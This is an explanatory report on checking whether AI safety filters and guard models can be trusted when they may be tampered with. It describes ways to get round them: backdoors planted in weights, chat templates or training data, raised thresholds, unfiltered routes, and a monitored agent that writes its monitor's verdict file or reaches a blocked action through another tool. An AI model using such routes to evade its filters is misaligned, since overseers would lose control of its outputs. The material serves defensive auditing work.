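# Verifying AI safety filters at runtime: whether a filter's verdicts can be trusted when the filter may be compromised

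## What a safety filter does and how it can be compromised

A safety filter reads what goes into or comes out of an AI model and decides whether it may pass. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants run filters alongside the main model because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, for example by placing an input filter before a safety-trained model and an output filter after it.

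A safety filter is software, so anyone who can change its code, settings or answers can turn off the protection while the service still appears protected. Whoever runs, buys or audits a filter therefore needs to know how often it judges wrongly, and also whether the filter that was tested is the one that ran, whether it ran on the right text, and whether the service acted on the result.

### The path of a message and the kinds of filter

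When a user sends a message to a chatbot, the service passes the text to an input filter. The filter returns a verdict, which is its decision on that piece of content, often with a score. An enforcement point, the component that releases or withholds content, then either passes the message to the main model or sends the user a refusal. If the message passes, the main model writes an answer, an output filter judges it, and an enforcement point releases or withholds it. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, write the filter's step as G(I, T) = (y, c). The filter takes an image I and a text T and returns a decision y, safe or unsafe. If the decision is unsafe, it also returns a risk category c, such as violent crime.

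The simplest filters are rules that list words and patterns or ban particular actions. A person can read them and they take very little compute to run, but they miss a lot. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists obfuscation and indirect phrasing as common ways to get past any filter that works on text alone, and adds that harmful intent may be spread over several turns of a conversation.

A guard model is a safety filter that is itself a trained model, such as Meta's Llama Guard. It can follow meaning as well as wording, so its verdicts depend heavily on how much of the conversation it reads. The AI company Anthropic used to run one guard model on inputs and another on outputs alone. Attackers got past the output filter by having the main model answer in coded language that made sense only next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes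 the replacement, an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt first and then judges question and answer together. It repeats this check on each new batch of text while the main model is still writing.

An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer, instead of the text. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies the activations x by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, written σ(w·x + b). A score above a threshold τ counts as unsafe. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at detecting requests for help with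 cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now runs probes of this kind in Gemini.

Large services combine these filters in a cascade, where a filter that takes little compute screens everything and a larger one checks only the uncertain cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for a probe's score. The probe passes content at or below the lower threshold and blocks content at or above the upper one, and a large language model decides the cases in between. Their cascade used the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. Anthropic's production system works similarly and flags 0.05% of real traffic.

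Saving compute this way creates two weaknesses. Someone who lowers the first stage's scores for some content also prevents that content from reaching the second stage, which uses more compute. A probe also depends on the model it reads, so if anyone retrains or replaces the main model, the same probe weights produce scores that nobody has tested.

### Runtime verification

In computer science, runtime verification covers techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property, a standard definition that *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) repeats. The property defines which runs are acceptable. Model checking instead examines all possible runs in advance, but it needs an accurate description of the whole system. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) presents observation as the complement for systems that are partly or wholly opaque. The drawback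 is that Bollig's monitor may return a question mark instead of true or false, because the events so far fit both a correct run and a faulty one.

A safety filter resembles a runtime monitor, which checks a system against a specification. Here the system is the main model and the specification is the content policy. When the filter itself is being verified, it becomes the system to monitor, and the specification requires that the tested filter judge every message and that the service follow its verdicts.

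Bollig shows how hard hidden faults can be to detect. He calls a fault diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred. He writes this as G(φ → F Kₐ P φ), where φ stands for the fault, G for "always", F for "eventually", Kₐ for "observer a knows that" and P for "at some time in the past". One of his example systems emits the signal p unless an invisible error occurs, then soon switches to r, so an observer who sees r can infer the error. Another continues to emit p after the error, so no observer can ever detect it.

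If a tampered filter starts passing everything, the operator will see a change in the share of messages it blocks. But if it gives every ordinary message its old verdict and errs only on messages that carry a secret mark, it looks like an intact filter until such a message arrives, and quite possibly afterwards. Watching verdicts can't rule out this kind of tampering, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a check that the weights in use are still the ones that were tested.

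### Mistakes, tampering and an example service

Intact filters err often. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on examples from the ToxicChat dataset. The guard model caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. Shi and colleagues, with full access to guard models' weights, made imperceptible changes to harmless pictures that got the models to reject them in 78% to 84% of attempts. Anthropic's filters look much stronger, but people the company paid to attack them still found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

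Some of this error is unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that no filter can exactly separate permitted from forbidden outputs if the policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Under the theorem's assumptions, a filter that blocks every forbidden output for such a policy must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

In a compromised filter, by contrast, someone has altered the weights, code, settings, inputs or verdicts. The filters in the studies above all worked as built, so testing them on a good sample of the same traffic would have predicted roughly how often they err. Tests run before the tampering don't show how a compromised filter will behave. An attacker who has altered the filter can also send a request without disguising it, instead of having to find a wording or picture that fools the filter, and perhaps a new one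 after the next update.

An invented service helps with the sizes involved. Suppose it handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its intact filter misses 5% of the harmful ones. Then 50 harmful messages get through each day and the filter stops 950. (This is generous. With the hit rate that Jin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3, 460 would get through.)

Broad tampering weakens the filter on harmful content in general. In the example, the filter could then pass half of the day's 1,000 harmful messages, or all of them. Targeted tampering changes verdicts only on content that carries a mark the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase. It is called a backdoor when the change is in a model's weights. If 10 of the 1,000 harmful messages carry the mark and all 10 pass, and the filter still misses 5% of the other 990, about 60 harmful messages get through that day instead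 of 50.

The operator cannot see any of these figures directly, because harmful messages that pass look like all the other messages that pass. The operator can see how many messages are blocked. Leaving false alarms aside, broad tampering cuts that number from 950 to 500 or to zero, which should be easy to notice. Targeted tampering cuts it only to about 940, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Even if users sent exactly 1,000 harmful messages every day, chance alone would typically move the count by about 7 (the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9), and in practice the number of harmful messages also varies. Ten messages may also do more damage than 500, since the attacker picks which ten.

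### Three claims behind a verdict

For a verdict on a given message to deserve trust, three claims have to hold:

1. **Right filter.** The filter that ran is the one somebody tested, with the same weights, code, thresholds and policy text.
2. **Right content.** It ran on this exact content, meaning the text that the main model received or the user read.
3. **Verdict obeyed.** The enforcement point released or withheld the content as the verdict required.

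Any one of them can fail while the other two hold. For example, the right filter may receive only the first part of a long message, or it may judge the whole message correctly but too late to stop the service from releasing the answer.

Jin and colleagues built a system that comes close to proving the first two. For each answer, it produces a signed statement that links a fingerprint of the filter program, the user's input and the response. They warn against advertising this statement as a proof of safety, because a dishonest developer can study a public filter, find outputs that fool it, and then present a valid proof that the filter ran. All three claims can be true even when a harmful answer reaches the user. The claims let us apply a filter's test results to live traffic, so the assurance they give depends on how good those results are.

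### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a standard for components like this for more than fifty years. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. His panel worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

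A safety filter can meet the requirement of constant invocation, but services easily get this wrong. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are AI models that write files and run commands on a developer's computer, and found that a check covers only its own path. When one tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through another. Under Anderson's rule for deliberate exceptions, programs exempt from the check become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard as the rest of it. A service that exempts its internal traffic from filtering therefore makes every internal account part of its filter.

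Tamper-proofing is also an engineering problem, and a matter of degree. A guard model fails the size requirement. Anderson's panel judged GCOS III, an operating system that ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions with its supporting software, too large to analyse completely. The version of Llama Guard 3 used by Jin and colleagues has 8 billion parameters. Parameters are also harder to interpret than instructions, because nobody can tell what a parameter is for by looking at it. Other software has met the requirement. Li and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved it correct, but they grade a monitor whose correctness depends on a model as only partly verifiable.

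Testing cannot rule out a backdoor in a filter. In the 1970s, hired groups called "tiger teams" tried to break into systems, and Anderson observed that when such a team fails, the system's security is still unknown. Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers, which is good evidence of how well an intact filter resists skilled people. But the testers could have missed a backdoor that responds only to a mark none of them knew.

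Some narrower properties can still be verified. An enforcement point can be a short program that releases content only when a valid verdict arrives, and people can analyse a short program completely. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* gives an exact monitor for specified actions, provided the monitor can observe and intercept all of them. Nobody can verify that the 8-billion-parameter guard model classifies every input correctly, but anyone with a copy can verify that it is the same model that passed the tests. They can do this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of the file changes.

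### Where tampering can happen, and who could do it

The people who might tamper with a filter differ mainly in what they can access. An outsider has no account on the filter's machines and must break in or work through something the service takes from the public, such as training text. A supplier provides the weights, the software libraries or the hardware. Anderson's panel saw no way to guarantee that nobody had inserted a "trap door", a hidden way around the controls, into a system maintained by its manufacturer. An insider works for the service and can change some of its parts.

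The operator runs the whole service and can change every part of the filter. Jin and colleagues designed their system to guard against this adversary, a developer who advertises a filter and then skips it or runs a modified one. The attacker could also be another tenant, an unrelated customer who rents space on the same physical machine in a cloud data centre.

The monitored model can also be an adversary if it acts on the computer where its filter keeps files. Li and colleagues found that one of the monitors they examined stored its verdict in a file that the monitored agent could write to. They did not try to exploit this. When they cut the monitor off or fed it garbled replies, it blocked the action as it should.

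| Place | What tampering changes there | Who could do it | Claim it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples teach the guard model to pass marked content | Outsider, supplier, insider | None, if it precedes the tests: the tested filter already contains the backdoor |
| Weights | An edited or substituted file replaces the tested one | Supplier, insider, operator | Right filter |
| Code and dependencies | The filter program or a library computes something else, or alters the text before the filter reads it | Supplier, insider, operator, an outsider who takes over a library | Right filter; sometimes right content |
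| Thresholds and policy text | A higher threshold or a deleted category lets more through | Insider, operator | Right filter |
| Routing | Messages skip the filter, reach another version of it, or arrive incomplete | Insider, operator, a monitored model with a second path to the outside | Right content or right filter |
| Host machine and memory | Weights, text or scores change while the filter runs | Operator, insider, another tenant, an outsider who has broken in | Any of the three |
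| Returned verdict | "Unsafe" turns into "safe" on the way back, or the enforcement point ignores it | Insider, operator, an outsider on the network, the monitored model | Verdict obeyed |

If training data was poisoned before the filter was tested, the tested filter already contains the backdoor, and every later check that the right filter is running will succeed. Identity checks therefore have to trace where the weights came from and what data they were trained on.

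Tampering with thresholds and policy text deserves more attention than it usually gets. Planting a backdoor in a guard model takes skill and access to its training or weights, but anyone who can edit the settings file can raise the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.99. The edit leaves the hash of the weights unchanged and looks like routine tuning. Because this is broad tampering, it should cause a visible drop in the number of blocked messages, if someone is monitoring that number.

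### The regress of checkers

Every remedy for an entry in the table adds a checker that an attacker could also compromise. For example, an attacker may have altered the program that compares hashes, or the supposedly clean copy of the filter kept for comparison. Anderson's panel had the same problem with the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Building a reference monitor requires a compiler, and the compiler could insert a trap door. The panel therefore wanted either a certified compiler or an independent check of the compiler's output. It also assumed that the hardware worked properly, and it wanted people with full security clearances to write the critical parts in a secure environment, but it did not ask for a further check on those people.

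Newer designs also have limits, though different ones. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) offers a proof that an AI agent never leaves a set of safe states, but the proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every action and that the model can neither read nor modify the monitor. The threat model in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) excludes attackers who can bypass or disable the monitor or change its policy. These assumptions are fair for the problems the two papers address, but someone who suspects the filter itself can't take them for granted.

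Jin and colleagues guard against tampering by running the filter in a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Their design still requires trusting Amazon, which rents out the machines, because Amazon's system has to fingerprint the code correctly and keep the signing keys safe.

The trusted computing base of a security claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. No design eliminates it, but a designer can shrink it, place it with a party that has little to gain from tampering, or divide it between two parties so that an attacker has to defeat both. Dividing it helps only if the two are really separate. If two guard models come from the same supplier and run on the same machine, one poisoned update or one stolen administrator password can defeat both at once, which engineers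 call a common-cause failure.

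## Checking that the installed filter is the one that was tested

To confirm that the right filter is running, an operator or auditor needs an exact description of the filter that passed the tests. Checking whether the installed files match that description takes seconds and requires no judgement. Making the description complete is harder, and so is deciding how much to trust a matching filter when the tested one may already contain a backdoor.

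### From a list of files to a check at loading

The evaluator starts by fixing a list of everything that can change a verdict. For a guard model the list includes:

- the weights, at the same numerical precision as in the tests, since a compressed copy can judge differently
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads
- the prompt template, which wraps the message in fixed text and labels the speakers
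- the policy text, which defines what counts as forbidden
- the thresholds that turn scores into decisions
- the filter's own code
- the exact version of every library that the code uses

Next, the evaluator hashes each file and records the hashes in a manifest. In the format that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, each entry pairs a file's path with its hash. The evaluator signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered it since. Hashing takes little time. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 GB, so a processor that hashes 1 GB a second finishes in 16 seconds.

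The hash covers the compiled program, but people review the source code. A reproducible build lets them check that the program came from that source. The developers fix the compiler version, the time stamps and everything else that could vary, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same program, bit for bit. Two organisations can then compile it separately and compare hashes. This rarely works for weights, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each training run, and the rounding differences accumulate. Few evaluators could afford to repeat a large training run anyway, so they mostly rely on records of what went into it.

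The signer could still sign two manifests, show the clean one to the auditor and install the other on some machines. A transparency log, which is a public list that people can add to but can't remove entries from without leaving evidence, makes this risky. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that one entry is among n takes only about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. If every machine refuses manifests that are missing from the log, the second manifest has to appear in it too, and the evaluator can ask what it is for. This works only if somebody reads the log. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that every part of a deployment should come from an artefact the public can audit, since users otherwise learn only that some unknown program is running unaltered.

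Finally, the program that loads the filter recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry, and does not start if any check fails. If these checks ran only at download, someone could change the files on disk before they were loaded. A check at loading still cannot detect later changes in memory, and a dishonest operator can remove it. An outside auditor therefore needs evidence that the operator can't fake, such as a measurement made inside a trusted execution environment.

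### The current standards

The usual standard for software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for recording how a package was built. Its *Build* track has three levels above zero. At level 1, the package comes with provenance, a record of who built it, from what and by which process, but anyone can forge that record. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which makes it possible to detect whether someone tampered with the package after the build. Level 3 also requires the platform to prevent builds from influencing each other and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps. An insider or a thief with stolen credentials would have to break the build platform to forge the record.

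SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a track for writing, reviewing and managing source code (SLSA, 2025). A working draft, summarised in SLSA's *What's new*, adds tracks for the build environment and third-party dependencies. The build levels alone don't show whether the libraries a package depends on are safe.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) model signing project that signs models of any format and size. It works with ordinary keys and certificates or with Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to a login identity so that signers have no long-lived key to lose. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person verifying a model also states whose signature they expect. This matters because anyone can upload a copy of a well-known model under a similar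 name and sign it themselves.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the project, says that the model hub Kaggle signs models at upload and verifies them on its own servers. He describes checks built into PyTorch and similar frameworks, which would stop a model with a bad signature from loading, as something for the future.

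The signature format currently holds one statement per file. Version 2 is meant to combine several, such as a test score and a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another. Maruseac's group had not yet settled the format and worried, among other things, that somebody could delete a line, which for a safety filter might be the record of a failed test.

The tool treats a model as a folder of files, so an operator can already use it for the template, policy text and thresholds by putting them in that folder.

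### Same weights, different verdicts

Operators often leave those small files out, and an invented example shows the risk. A guard model scores four messages between 0 and 1, and the tested configuration blocks anything at 0.5 or above. Two altered copies have the same weights as the tested one, but somebody has raised the threshold to 0.99 in the first and changed the prompt template in the second so that it treats messages with a secret mark differently.

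| Message | Tested configuration | Threshold raised to 0.99 | Altered template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 0.995, blocked | 0.995, blocked | 0.995, blocked |
| Harmful but disguised | 0.82, blocked | 0.82, passed | 0.82, blocked |
| Openly harmful, with the mark | 0.995, blocked | 0.995, blocked | 0.03, passed |
| Harmless | 0.10, passed | 0.10, passed | 0.10, passed |

The raised threshold is broad tampering, while the altered template is targeted and behaves like a backdoor in the weights, even though the weights are unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrates this kind of attack on language models in general. The attacker doesn't need training data, training hardware or fine-tuning, and the change survives when the operator reloads the model. Guard models such as Llama Guard also read their input through a template, so they are presumably vulnerable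 too.

Checking files against a manifest that lists the template and the thresholds detects a change to either and identifies the altered file. But many services keep thresholds in a database or a settings panel so that staff can adjust them quickly, and a check of files on disk misses those values. The operator can export them to a signed file at each change, ideally with a second person's approval, and have the filter accept values only from that file.

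### The LiteLLM compromise

Libraries are the longest part of the list and the part operators control least. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to models from various providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both contained malicious code in the gateway's main server file. The code stole passwords, cloud credentials and access keys. No published account mentions altered verdicts, but the code ran inside a program that handles every message, a useful position for bypassing a filter.

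LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its other numbers fit the longer time. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would allow only 68,000 downloads, even if every install fetched the newest version.

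The attackers appear to have got in through a security tool meant to check the software. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, trace the theft of their publishing credentials to a compromised version of Trivy, a scanner in their build pipeline. The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, and it kept long-lived credentials where every step could read them.

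A lock file that records hashes would have protected users, because the installer would have rejected the altered versions when their hashes didn't match. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pins its dependencies, was unaffected. But PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version. It also warns that a list of version numbers is not a lock file. Until recently, someone with stolen credentials could add a new file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI blog post quoted in Willison (2026).

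A provenance check could also have caught the attack. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack, noted in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that version 1.82.8 had no matching release on the project's GitHub page. If the package had come with SLSA level 3 provenance and users had required it, stolen upload credentials would not have been enough to carry out the attack. LiteLLM has since moved to short-lived publishing credentials and begun signing its Docker images.

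PyPI also recommends a waiting period, such as refusing any package less than three days old. That would have worked here, but only because other people installed the package sooner and noticed the problem. Comparing the download with the hash displayed on PyPI would not have helped, because PyPI computes that hash from whatever the attacker uploads. The download has to be compared with a hash recorded when the filter was tested.

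### Valid signatures on bad filters

A valid signature shows who signed which bytes. If someone tampers with the filter before it is signed, the altered filter still gets a valid signature. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged each other's training jobs by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model from which training resumes. If the company had signed the finished model, the signature would have been valid.

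Even for ordinary software, reviewing the source code can't fully verify what is installed. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password to the login program whenever it compiles it. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice, so the attacker makes a second alteration, which causes the compiler to add both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker then compiles the altered compiler and deletes both alterations from its source. After that, the compiler produces compromised copies of itself and the login program from clean source code, so reading the source can't reveal the attack.

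David A. Wheeler's reply, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, is diverse double-compiling. Call the compiler's source code S, the suspect compiler A and a second compiler from another origin T. Write A(S) for the program that A produces from S. The test has three steps:

1. Confirm that A reproduces itself, so that A(S) = A.
2. Compile S with the second compiler to get B = T(S). B's bytes will differ from A's, because a different compiler made it, but it should behave in the same way.
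3. Compile S again with B, and compare B(S) with A.

If both compilers are clean, B and A implement the same source code and must produce identical output, so B(S) = A. If A contains Thompson's trick and T does not, B(S) differs from A. The test requires that compilation be deterministic and that T not contain the same trick, but T can have other flaws, even an unrelated trap. Wheeler carried out the test on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

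The method doesn't carry over to guard models. Two honest training runs usually give different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. A model's "source code" also includes its training data, where a poisoned example can go unnoticed because nobody reads millions of examples. Evaluators can therefore only examine the finished model.

### Undetectable backdoors

Such an examination can miss a deliberately planted backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest training algorithm, which returns a classifier h, with a dishonest one, which returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. The holder of the key can take any input x and find a nearby input x′ on which h̃ gives the opposite answer. A supplier who planted such a backdoor in a filter could therefore make any blocked message pass by changing it slightly.

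A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D is almost equally likely to raise an alarm for the two classifiers, so that |Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]| is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The results depend on what the tester can see:

- **Queries only (black-box).** If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and the altered version differ.
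- **Full access (white-box).** The tester also sees the weights and the training data. The paper proves undetectability for two simple kinds of model. One is built on random Fourier features, and the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. The other is a network with one hidden layer, and the proof assumes that Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

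The black-box theorem covers guard models, so an evaluator who can only query a supplier's filter can't rule out a backdoor, however many queries they send. Having the weights helps, because that theorem leaves open the possibility that the backdoor is visible in them. The white-box theorem doesn't cover anything like a modern guard model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out a weakness in the Fourier construction: an attacker without the key can efficiently find changes at least as effective as those the key provides.

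A later backdoor construction by Bogdanov and colleagues is closer to practice. It works in deep networks, and no test can detect it, even with unlimited computing power. However, the network's first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and there are strict limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Guard models built on language models don't normally meet these conditions.

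In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoored pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The backdoor worked in more than 93% of attempts on a standard set of small images. Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is chance. Their proof that the backdoor is undetectable compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which they added random noise. An evaluator who has the original's hash would therefore see that the file had changed, but a supplier can avoid this check by never publishing a clean original. The backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice.

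The results for language models are less settled. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites work by Draguns and colleagues on backdoors in transformers, the design behind current language models. Even testers with the weights can't efficiently trigger these backdoors, though they might still recognise that the model has been altered. Kalavasis and colleagues showed in theory that a language model can contain a backdoor that testers can't detect even with the weights, but their method relies on a cryptographic technique that Choudhary and colleagues consider impractical. So nobody has shown that inspecting a real guard model must fail, but if today's detectors find nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

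### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An evaluator who can't detect the backdoor might still be able to destroy it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The paper starts from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n correctly except on a random 15% of inputs, and someone needs x + y. They pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and have it add the two answers, so that u cancels out. If the errors are independent, all three calls are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), and repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains almost nothing, because the user almost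 never gives the program that pair.

The 2024 paper proves similar results for machine-learning models, using only queries. They hold if the correct labels, rather than the model's answers, come close to a function with a suitable structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The approach fails for safety filters because nobody knows how to replace a message with random other messages and calculate from their verdicts whether the original was harmful.

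Cruder methods offer weaker guarantees. An operator can train the model further on clean data, but the backdoors constructed in the 2022 paper survive this, and Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened theirs only inconsistently. Adding random noise to inputs helps only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

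### What an evaluator can still do

The most useful step is to control how training data reaches the filter. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) found that poisoning 1% of a guard model's training samples made it miss 87% of unsafe queries that carried content the attacker had chosen. An operator who retrains a filter on attacks seen in live traffic lets attackers write part of its training data. The evaluator should ask who can add examples, whether the operator signs each data set, and whether a record links every data set to the filters trained on it. That record lets the operator find and replace all the affected filters when a source turns out to be poisoned.

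The control has to extend to the random numbers used in training. In the white-box construction of 2022, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them jointly. Proving that the rest of the training was honest still takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

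An evaluator with enough money can also have another team train a second filter on separately collected data, from its own random starting point. The invented service from the previous section receives 1,000 harmful messages a day, 10 of which carry an attacker's mark and pass the compromised filter. Suppose the second filter also misses 5% of harmful messages, independently of the first. Leaving false alarms aside, it will block about 57 of the messages that the first filter passed that day, and nine or ten of them will carry the mark. A person can read 57 messages and may well notice an odd recurring phrase. But if both teams used the same poisoned data set, both filters would pass the marked messages, and comparing them would not reveal the attack.

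Evaluators should also keep their test sets secret, because a supplier who knows the test messages can make a weak filter classify those messages correctly, so that its measured error rate is too low. They should run the tests on their own machines, since a supplier who hosts the filter can copy the test messages as they arrive. Secrecy won't help them find an unknown mark, however. If a mark occurs in one ordinary message in a million, a test set of 10,000 messages has only about a 1% chance of containing it, and an attacker can choose a far rarer mark.

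## Making sure every message is filtered and every verdict is obeyed

A filter whose files match the manifest can still provide no protection. A message may reach the main model by a route that has no filter, the filter and the model may receive different text, or the service may release an answer without waiting for the verdict. Someone can cause any of these failures without modifying the filter, often by changing an ordinary setting, and they also happen by accident.

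### Routes around the filter

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models through its Bedrock service and offers a filter for them called Guardrails. A program that calls a model can attach a guardrail to its request or leave it out, so Datadog's cloud-monitoring product includes a rule, *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, that fails any access policy allowing programs to call a model without a guardrail.

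AWS has provided two ways to close this gap. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition for access policies that makes Bedrock reject any request that doesn't name the required guardrail. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator impose one guardrail on every Bedrock model call in all of an organisation's accounts. Enforcement then no longer depends on each team remembering to set its own policy, but an insider with access to the management account could weaken every filter from one place.

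Callers may still influence what the guardrail reads. Bedrock lets them tag the parts of a prompt to be evaluated, so a caller could leave the harmful part untagged. The organisation-wide policy has a setting for whether to respect these tags. The example in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* sets it to "honor", so an administrator who copies the example lets callers choose which parts the guardrail evaluates.

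Agents add more routes by which messages can go unfiltered. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail has no violence check for tool calls, so the requests it sends to tools and the replies it gets back aren't scanned for violence. *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* (Klymok, 2025), a December 2025 post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a worse case. A customer attached a filter to a model and tried to trigger every category through an agent, but nothing was blocked. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter worked in direct tests but that the agent path might not be enforcing it. This exchange does not confirm a defect, though the moderator mentioned similar reports from others.

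A project that uses Google's filter, Model Armor, can set a minimum level of screening for its calls to Gemini models. But according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a program can name its own filter template in a request, and that template overrides the minimum. Anyone who can edit the program and create a template can therefore choose a weaker filter for that program alone.

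### Text that the filter never reads

A gateway often decides which part of a conversation to send to the filter. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a plugin for the company's gateway that usually extracts only the last user message. The main model reads the whole conversation, so the filter may never receive all of a harmful request that is spread over several turns. Another gateway, agentgateway, sends the system prompt, messages and tool results by default, but a setting can exclude any of these. If the setting leaves no text to check, the gateway skips the filter.

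Long messages cause a similar problem. A guard model accepts a limited amount of text, and if the filter program cuts off the rest, the main model may still receive it. Components between the filter and the main model can also convert the character encoding, strip markup or unpack an attachment, turning what the filter received as a meaningless string into words the main model can read.

Some files can't go through the filter. Model Armor, for example, doesn't scan documents larger than 4 MB. LiteLLM's gateway blocks these files by default, but an operator can change one setting to let them through unscanned. Google's own integration doesn't screen uploaded files, so developers have to send them to Model Armor separately.

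### Missing and ignored verdicts

When a filter crashes or takes too long, the service has to either release the content or withhold it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure OpenAI completes the request without filtering. The reply has status code 200, which normally means success, and the only sign of the failure is an error entry in its contents. Google's platform likewise skips screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region.

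An application that checks only whether an answer arrived will treat an unfiltered answer as if it had passed the filter. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a successful answer without a block signal does not prove that screening ran, and advises operators to track skipped checks separately.

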